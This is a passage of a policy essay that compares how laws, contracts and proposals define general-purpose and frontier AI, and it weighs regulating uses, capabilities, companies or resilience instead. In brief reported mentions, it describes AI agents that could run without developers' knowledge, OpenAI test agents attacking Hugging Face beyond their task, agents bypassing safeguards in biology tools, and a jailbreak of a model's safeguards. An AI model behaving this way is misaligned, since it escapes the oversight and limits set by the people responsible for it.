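Distillation makes that case more important. A company could keep a very large model in-house and sell smaller ones trained to imitate it. It could then argue that the large model isn't on the market. The smaller ones might stay below 10^25 FLOP, because the large model's training doesn't count towards their total. The Commission could reply that the large model is essential to making the products, or it could designate the smaller ones. But the guidelines aren't binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the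 Act.

Waiting until a model reaches the market makes sense for risks from customer misuse, but loss of control could begin earlier. METR concluded from a study of internal models at four leading companies that agents there could plausibly start running without people's knowledge. If the narrower reading is correct, the law's duties on loss of control would not apply to some of the models where the danger is greatest.

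## How do other governments and companies draw the line?

Outside the EU, most laws on advanced AI cover models that are general-purpose and meet a second condition, usually training compute above 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Since June 2026, the US government has used a secret test of hacking ability instead. Comparisons with human performance appear in a company charter, a contract, a Senate bill and a public petition, but not in the main laws now in force.

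| Definition | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Breadth, and ability matching the best models | None in law | Nobody |
| US "dual-use foundation model", 2023 (revoked) | Breadth and dangerous abilities, with 10^26 operations as a stand-in | Reports to the government | Developers, under Commerce Department conditions |
| California's SB 53 | Breadth and 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Safety plans and incident reports | Developers, subject to the attorney general |
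| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | Developers, subject to the Department of Financial Services |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, plus ministry criteria | Risk management and incident monitoring | Science ministry |
| China's generative AI rules | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and registration | Cyberspace Administration |
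| US "covered frontier model", 2026 | Hacking ability on a classified test | Voluntary early access for the government | Director of the National Security Agency |
| Proposed Manchester Compact | None yet | Human oversight, disclosure and outside checks | Not settled |
| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement, 2025 version | AGI | End of some payments and rights | Independent panel |
| Senate bill on "artificial superintelligence" | Matching people at most tasks, with autonomy and self-modification | Options for Congress, including nationalisation | Energy Department |
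| Statement on Superintelligence | Far outperforming all people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Ban on development | Not specified |

### Two definitions from 2023

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration about risks at the "frontier" of AI. The declaration defined the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrow AI that has harmful abilities at a similar level.

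The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, every model as capable as GPT-4 counts, and there are now many. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses nearly the same wording but treats it as a "moving relative benchmark", which is the usual meaning of "frontier". The ambiguity did little harm because the declaration imposed no duties.

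President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the declaration, did impose duties. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in many contexts, and performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if safeguards blocked these abilities, or if it lacked them but someone could easily add them.

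Until the Commerce Department set detailed conditions, an interim rule used training compute as a proxy for these abilities. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Such a biological model may only handle biological tasks, so the interim rule covered some narrow AI even though the definition required breadth.

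The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes.

### California and New York

California and New York kept the figure of 10^26. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes its requirements). It has three main definitions:

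- A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A *large frontier developer* has trained a frontier model, or started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

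The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 6 × 1 trillion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. If reinforcement learning takes another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model on release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in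 a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangerous behaviours, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use because it leaves room for dispute about models that never reach the market.

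The revenue test exempts a start-up with few customers from the heaviest duties. It also exempts a laboratory that spends billions of investors' dollars and sells nothing, even if its model is as dangerous as a high-revenue company's.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different test. It applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). According to Mondaq, a large developer was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced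 the spending test with a revenue test and brought the law close to California's. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's original bill also covered some models that had cost only $5 million in computing, if developers had trained them to imitate a frontier model. California has no such rule, and MultiState reports that New York's final Act follows California on which models it covers. New York therefore seems to have dropped the provision, which would have closed the distillation gap, though the Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

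### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, regulates uses and models separately. It classifies AI as "high-impact" based on its use, and the category includes systems that make important decisions in fields such as medicine, lending and hiring. A program that ranked the furniture importer's job applicants could therefore be high-impact even if its developer had used very little computing power.

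Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet the science ministry's criteria for how advanced and risky the technology is. Their developers have to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor safety incidents. When the Act took effect, officials said that no existing model met all the conditions, so the rule is mainly a preparation for future models.

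China's main rules for chatbots, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They use neither a compute threshold nor a test of generality. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

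The Chinese measures therefore apply to a model based on its audience and what it might tell them. A small chatbot with millions of users could face more scrutiny than a far more capable model that a company uses only for research, because the measures exclude services that aren't open to the public. China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, but it doesn't create a legal category for the models that might cause it.

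### The US framework of June 2026

The order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 contains no compute threshold and doesn't require a model to be general. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out this procedure:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
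2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

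This wording could cover a narrow program that only breaks into computers, but it would not cover a system that could learn every office job within a week if that system were poor at hacking. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

Fortune (2026) reports that leading companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to the detailed framework at a White House meeting in August, but the administration decided not to publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

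Leaving out open models may help American companies that publish theirs, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds, since developers can't recall an open model.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the framework and related records in September. The government withheld all 60 pages it found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index, which lists a seven-page framework dated July 31. The other records include 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is from June 25, so officials were approving partners five weeks before the framework's date.

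The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that developers can do little to challenge a designation when the evidence is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold, but that doesn't justify hiding the general criteria or leaving companies without a clear way to appeal.

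### The action against Anthropic

Ten days after the order ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's letter named the two products and did not apply a published threshold.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the department most likely relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, by letter. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The legal basis is uncertain because export controls haven't traditionally covered remote access, and customers use these models remotely while the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

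David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

Rozenshtein also reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. If so, hacking ability alone can't explain the choice. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

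The government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing because companies have seen what happens to those that refuse. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, likewise describes the Anthropic directive as the mandatory approval the order had disclaimed.

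OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, so its compliance doesn't prove coercion. But it had just seen a rival lose its two best products for more than two weeks, which gave it good reason not to refuse.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

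The proposal doesn't yet define which systems it would cover. Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. Whether that is happening depends on how a company develops its models as well as on what the models can do, so a government couldn't detect it just by testing a finished product. The government would need to know how much of the research people still directed, and only the companies have that information.

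The first guardrail may also be difficult to meet. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain wants an international agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek one before introducing its own AI legislation.

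### AGI in a charter and a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start helping it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge the project's chances and values itself, so the promise depends heavily on the company's goodwill.

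OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the same idea financial consequences. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 and received rights to its technology, excluding AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. Press reports in late 2024 described a later agreement that tied AGI to the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit. This test is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A company could earn that much from a mediocre model with a billion users, or earn very little from a system that met Russell's definition.

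In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. The panel removed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early. In April 2026, the companies changed the terms again so that the payments would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, which is much easier to plan around than a disputed concept.

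### Superintelligence in a bill and a petition

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that could work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals and match or exceed people at most tasks, including learning. Such a system might also be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

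This definition is closer to AGI than to the usual meaning of superintelligence, because the system only has to match people. It is also fairly close to Russell's definition, but it sets no speed for learning and adds autonomy and self-modification.

The senators used this comparison with humans to describe the danger, but the bill's immediate duties depend on training compute. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would use what it learned to propose ways for Congress to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

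The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, has a much higher threshold, since it concerns AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories, who include Russell, want to prohibit the development of such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A self-modifying system that did most jobs as well as an average professional could be superintelligent under the Senate bill but not under the statement.

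The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether those conditions have been met. A ban on development would also have to apply before the superintelligence existed, when nobody could test it against people. Regulators could act against laboratories that declare superintelligence their goal, as some do. If a company described the same work as building a better assistant, regulators would need an earlier sign, such as its training compute, its models' results on dangerous tasks, or the share of its research that AI already does.

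## Should policy single out uses, dangerous capabilities or companies instead?

Instead of basing AI rules on generality, governments could regulate particular uses, dangerous capabilities or the companies that build the most advanced systems. They could also try to make society more resilient. Each approach handles some risks better than a general-purpose category does but leaves a large gap, and most can work alongside the category.

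### Uses

AI does harm in particular settings, and those settings usually have regulators already. Medical regulators know how to run a trial, and bank supervisors can recognize a reckless loan. Neither has to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Supporters of regulating uses add that it leaves developers free to experiment.

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant, built on a general model, to decide which patients a doctor should see first. A medical regulator could make the supplier test it on past cases and set a maximum rate of missed emergencies. Such testing would reveal more than a general benchmark. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models can pass medical exams, but in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

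Suppose a man at home asks an ordinary chatbot, based on the same model, whether his chest pain is serious. Nobody has sold him a medical product, so it is unclear what the regulator should inspect. The regulator could treat every chatbot that answers health questions as a medical device, but then financial and legal regulators could claim authority over the same chatbots on the same grounds. If regulators found that the model was overconfident about drug doses, they would still need its developer to correct it.

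Use-based rules do even less about cyberattacks. Breaking into computers is already a crime, so a rule against doing it with AI gives an attacker little new reason to stop. According to the safety report, one AI developer said in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. The developer could have refused the requests or closed the account, and the victims could have had better security. Existing regulators can demand better security from banks and hospitals, but they have little authority over the developer.

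Sometimes no user has chosen the harmful use. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was only testing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model can acquire dangerous tendencies during training that its later users can rarely detect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate risks from frontier models.

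Rules on uses can be burdensome too. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Social media algorithms decide who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job there. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, which they say the bill would probably have exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

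### Dangerous capabilities

A narrow AI system can be extremely dangerous. The safety report mentions a tool that chemists designed to make molecules less toxic. Researchers needed only trivial changes to get it to make them more toxic. A law based on generality would not cover this tool, because it couldn't do other tasks such as answering an email or planning an attack.

Some specialised biology tools are more worrying than others. The safety report says that 23% of the highest-performing ones had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These figures come from the Global Risk Index, a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the researchers found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 and assessed 57 in detail. They scored each of the 57 on how much its abilities could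 help with misuse, and on how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 received the highest rating, Red, and 15 received Amber.

The 23% is therefore 13 of the 57 tools, and the 61.5% is 8 of those 13. The researchers picked the 57 for being advanced and varied, so the percentages may not hold for the other thousand or so tools. Availability also counted towards the score, so it is less surprising that most of the Red tools were open. But even eight freely available tools of this kind would be a serious problem.

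Compute thresholds are a poor way to find such tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Where training compute is known, it ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Even the top of that range is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much, because progress in biology seems to depend more on good data than on computing power.

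Epoch AI also found documented safeguards in 95% of the frontier language models in its database, but in only 1.4% of the other models. Many of the others may be harmless and not need safeguards. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that specialised tools may still pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy.

AlphaFold 3 and some biological foundation models count as general-purpose under the safety report's definition. Researchers used one of these foundation models to design a heavily modified virus, though the virus infects only bacteria.

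Large AI companies already apply capability thresholds to their general models. A company describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and tests new models for it before release. If a model has the ability, or the tests can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards such as filters on requests and answers. The safety report gives these examples from 2025:

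| Company | Framework | Threshold | Model that led to extra precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High capability | GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | AI Safety Level 3 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Early warning for a Critical Capability Level | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted without definitive evidence that their models had crossed the threshold for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal so little. It still concludes that Anthropic was largely justified. That seems right, because an unnecessary filter would mostly inconvenience biologists,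 which is much less harmful than the epidemic a missing filter could contribute to.

This kind of uncertainty is harder to handle in law. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if legal duties began only when a developer discovered a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A law based on capabilities therefore needs some other way to decide who must run the tests. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, says that leaving this to the companies hasn't worked well, because all three of the top companies have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years.

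Generality still affects how dangerous narrow tools are. Many biology tools are hard to use, but an AI agent can choose one, run it and explain the results to someone who couldn't have managed alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may create risks that neither technology poses to the same degree alone. It cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may bypass or disable them. Testers who examined only the tool or only the agent could miss these risks.

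### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would put the main duties on large developers. Their sample law covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky if the bank's procedures fail. A drug doesn't change in that way after it leaves the factory, so it makes more sense to regulate drugs one at a time.

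They also think that models are becoming harder to regulate individually. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, was much smaller than the full o1 model and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new". Under a company-based law, a developer could instead report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it is training, storing or using.

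A law aimed at the company could cover risks that rules for individual models might miss. For example, a developer might keep its strongest model for its own staff, sell small models distilled from it, and forget to cancel a dismissed engineer's access to its training code. Lawyers could argue over whether the EU's rules cover the strongest model, and the small ones might fall below the compute threshold. The engineer's access isn't a property of any model, so those rules might not cover it, even though a thief could use the code to build a model as dangerous as the developer's strongest.

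It would not cover the chemists with the toxicity tool, whose budget is far below $1 billion. It would also miss smaller developers that catch up with the leaders. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones. Some closed models refused almost all of the paper's dangerous biology questions, but even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half. Computing costs are also falling. At the rate that Genewein and colleagues' figures imply, computing that costs $1 billion today will cost about $60 million in two years.

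Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they don't have a very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They are more confident about companies that might split up to stay below $1 billion, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one. They would keep some rules on models and uses but give them a smaller role.

Their proposal also relies on the idea of generality. The $1 billion includes only spending on models meant to "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks" with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical person's. Without that condition, the law might cover a company that spent $1 billion on software for self-driving cars. The wording is closer to Russell's definition than the EU's is, because it refers to both adaptability and human ability. However, the condition depends on what the developer is aiming for, so nobody has to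 prove that a finished model meets the standard.

California's law already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a more ambitious company-based approach, in which a self-regulatory organisation would write binding rules for all frontier developers. Companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, which regulates the American securities industry this way, as a precedent. Critics worry that the AI industry would end up controlling its own regulator.

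### Resilience and "normal technology"

Resilience means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm. It doesn't require anyone to identify the dangerous systems first. Its best-known advocates are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count even electricity and the internet as "normal".

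According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, they divide technological change into three stages. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. They argue that most recent progress in generative AI has been invention, and that widespread use will take much longer.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to improve quickly, and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless people found better ways to run them. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they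 think aligning models and limiting their spread can't be the only defences. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

The case for resilience is strongest against an engineered virus. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and public health agencies can detect outbreaks earlier. Cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs would also help. Most of these measures work whether the attacker used a chatbot, a specialised tool or no AI at all. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack that is likely to fail is less tempting.

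These defences need constant maintenance. Zakaria writes that Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated sequences could get past the screening software DNA companies used. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software can now detect some sequences like these.

Slow diffusion is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it can hold back defenders more than attackers. The safety report notes that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors that need reliability. Attackers can adopt AI tools without going through a formal procurement process.

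People who expect faster change have criticised the whole approach. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't show that the essay is wrong. The possibility of general-purpose AI in the strong sense is a better reason to doubt it. Diffusion is slow partly because people have to learn new tools and redesign their jobs, and a system that could quickly learn any job could do much of this itself. Other delays would remain, because the system couldn't make patients in a trial recover sooner or force a court to accept its work.

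How much the bottlenecks would shrink depends on whether AI becomes good at long, open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. This result supports their view of current systems, but it may not last, so they plan to repeat the test.

The two sides agree on several policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a 2025 article by Kapoor and others, supports transparency from developers, independent audits, and governments that can track AI progress. It also opposes letting AI run critical systems autonomously and allowing recursive self-improvement without monitoring. Many of these measures target the companies that build the most advanced general models, so people can support special rules for those companies without expecting superintelligence.

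### The objection that AGI is a bad goal

Other critics object to the idea of general intelligence itself. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to set good goals and to agree on who should choose them. They want the field to pursue several specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. They suggest that if the field needs one shared goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

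A related complaint is that these terms are marketing. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for the varied projects in a grant proposal, and companies now apply the term to everything from protein prediction to transcription. She thinks this grouping helps sell the products because it suggests that a single technology can do it all.

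Bender's criticism is a good reason to be suspicious of laws that cover "AI" as a whole. It is weaker against the general-purpose category, which separates a chess program from a model that can write code, give medical advice and answer customers' questions. A single product has all of those abilities, however its maker advertises it.

Defining a category also doesn't mean endorsing what belongs to it. Fire codes have a category for highly flammable materials without promoting their use. Similarly, a government could think that building AGI is a terrible idea and still need to define it to forbid it. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observed in 2024 that a distinct legal category for the most advanced systems was one of the few proposals on which industry and government mostly agreed.

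Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that engineers can test a system built for a specific application, but can't properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. They meant this as an objection to building AGI. But models with an open-ended range of uses are already on sale, so the argument also supports giving those models separate rules.

The worry about distraction is more convincing, because legislators have limited time and a debate about superintelligence can draw attention away from unfair hiring software or bad medical advice. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses while its rules for general-purpose models have gone ahead. Nothing shows that the model rules caused the delay, but job applicants are still waiting for protection. Dismissing the subject as hype also has drawbacks. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that much of the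 political left has done this, leaving others to debate a technology that could affect billions of people's livelihoods.

### Which approaches can be combined

Rules on uses work easily alongside rules on general-purpose models because the two apply to different people. For the hospital's assistant, the model's developer could document and test the model, and the assistant's supplier could run the medical trial. EU law already divides the work roughly this way, although it no longer relies on intended purpose alone.

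Rules based on dangerous capabilities can use the general-purpose category as a first filter. Developers of broad models above a certain size would have to test for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine which safeguards they needed. Developers would have less to gain from avoiding tests, because the duty to test wouldn't depend on what they found. They could still test badly, so outside checks would matter.

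Rules for companies can be added to cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as code theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. Under it, the law would cover a developer's wider activities once the developer trained a single model above a compute threshold.

Narrow biology tools need a separate rule whichever of these combinations a government chooses. President Biden's 2023 order tried to cover them with a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but Epoch AI's findings suggest that compute is the wrong measure for this field. RAND is building an observatory that will continually rate new tools by their abilities and availability and share the details only with trusted governments. Regulators could use such ratings to decide which tools need restricted access, but they would have to act before release because restrictions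 do little once a tool is open source.

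## Could specialised systems provide the benefits instead?

If narrower systems could do most of the same useful work, people could avoid many of the risks of general-purpose AI by not building it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes AI provided as a large collection of separate services. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes restricting systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Specialised systems can replace general ones in many jobs, but neither proposal eliminates generality.

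### AI as a set of services

In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. When people need something new, other AI services help them develop and test it. AI can still speed up AI research, because research is also a set of tasks, but no system has to rewrite itself.

Drexler draws the boundary between developing a system and using it. Suppose the furniture importer wants help with returns. A development service asks about his refund rules, trains a program on past claims, tests it and delivers it. The finished program can't learn bookkeeping, so he has to order another one if he wants help with that. Because the program doesn't change between upgrades, an inspector can test it thoroughly.

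A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler points out that a translation system might benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, but it only turns one text into another. He also argues that stronger optimisation makes such a system safer, because effort spent on anything but the task would be wasted. This argument is plausible for translation, but less plausible when a system can gain by going outside its task, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do.

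Drexler's proposal keeps general abilities. He writes that the "C" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), his model, is "effectively equivalent to the 'G' in AGI". If a development service could quickly produce a good system for any human job, the service and its products together would meet Russell's definition. The advantage is that the learning would happen where people could supervise it.

He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. Advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and he thinks someone probably will build them unless others actively prevent it. His model is a safer way to organise AI, but it would need other measures to stop people from building unsafe agents.

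### Restricting three properties in combination

Aguirre would use the law for this. He argues that the worst risks come from combining autonomy (acting without much human oversight), generality (a wide range of tasks and the ability to learn new ones) and intelligence (expert-level performance). By his definitions, a self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and AlphaFold is intelligent but not general. GPT-4 is general, but neither autonomous nor intelligent enough to count as strong in those respects. The rules get stricter as a system combines more of the three:

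| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirements | No requirements |
| One property | No requirements | Depends on risk and use |
| Two properties | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus an off switch that nobody can remove |
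| All three, and above a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The caps are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, and they would stay in place until countries agreed to lift them. The training cap is 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Aguirre's method also counts the training of any large model towards the total of a small model that learned from it, which closes the distillation gap in the EU's rules.

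Governments could enforce the caps through the supply of chips. ASML alone makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Manufacturers could design the chips to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. The caps would have to fall over time, though. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^28 FLOP today would fit under the cap in about two and a half years.

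The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, but are probably too high to prevent AGI. Drexler estimates that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match or exceed the human brain's raw computing capacity, and Aguirre's cap on running a model is 100,000 times that. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit probably wouldn't stop AGI unless it were quite low.

He relies more on liability to discourage AGI. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had been careful. If several companies were responsible, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Ordinary fault-based rules would apply if a developer could show that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used no more than a tenth of the computing the caps allow. The importer's refund program would easily qualify for the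 ordinary rules because it is narrow.

General models would be harder to classify as "passive", because Aguirre requires a passive system to stay that way even after modest modification, and users can turn many chatbots into agents by adding tools. The best current models probably count as strong in all three properties, given their results on long programming tasks. Aguirre wanted to act before such systems arrived, but a government that adopted his rules now would have to restrict products already on sale.

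### Are specialists more efficient?

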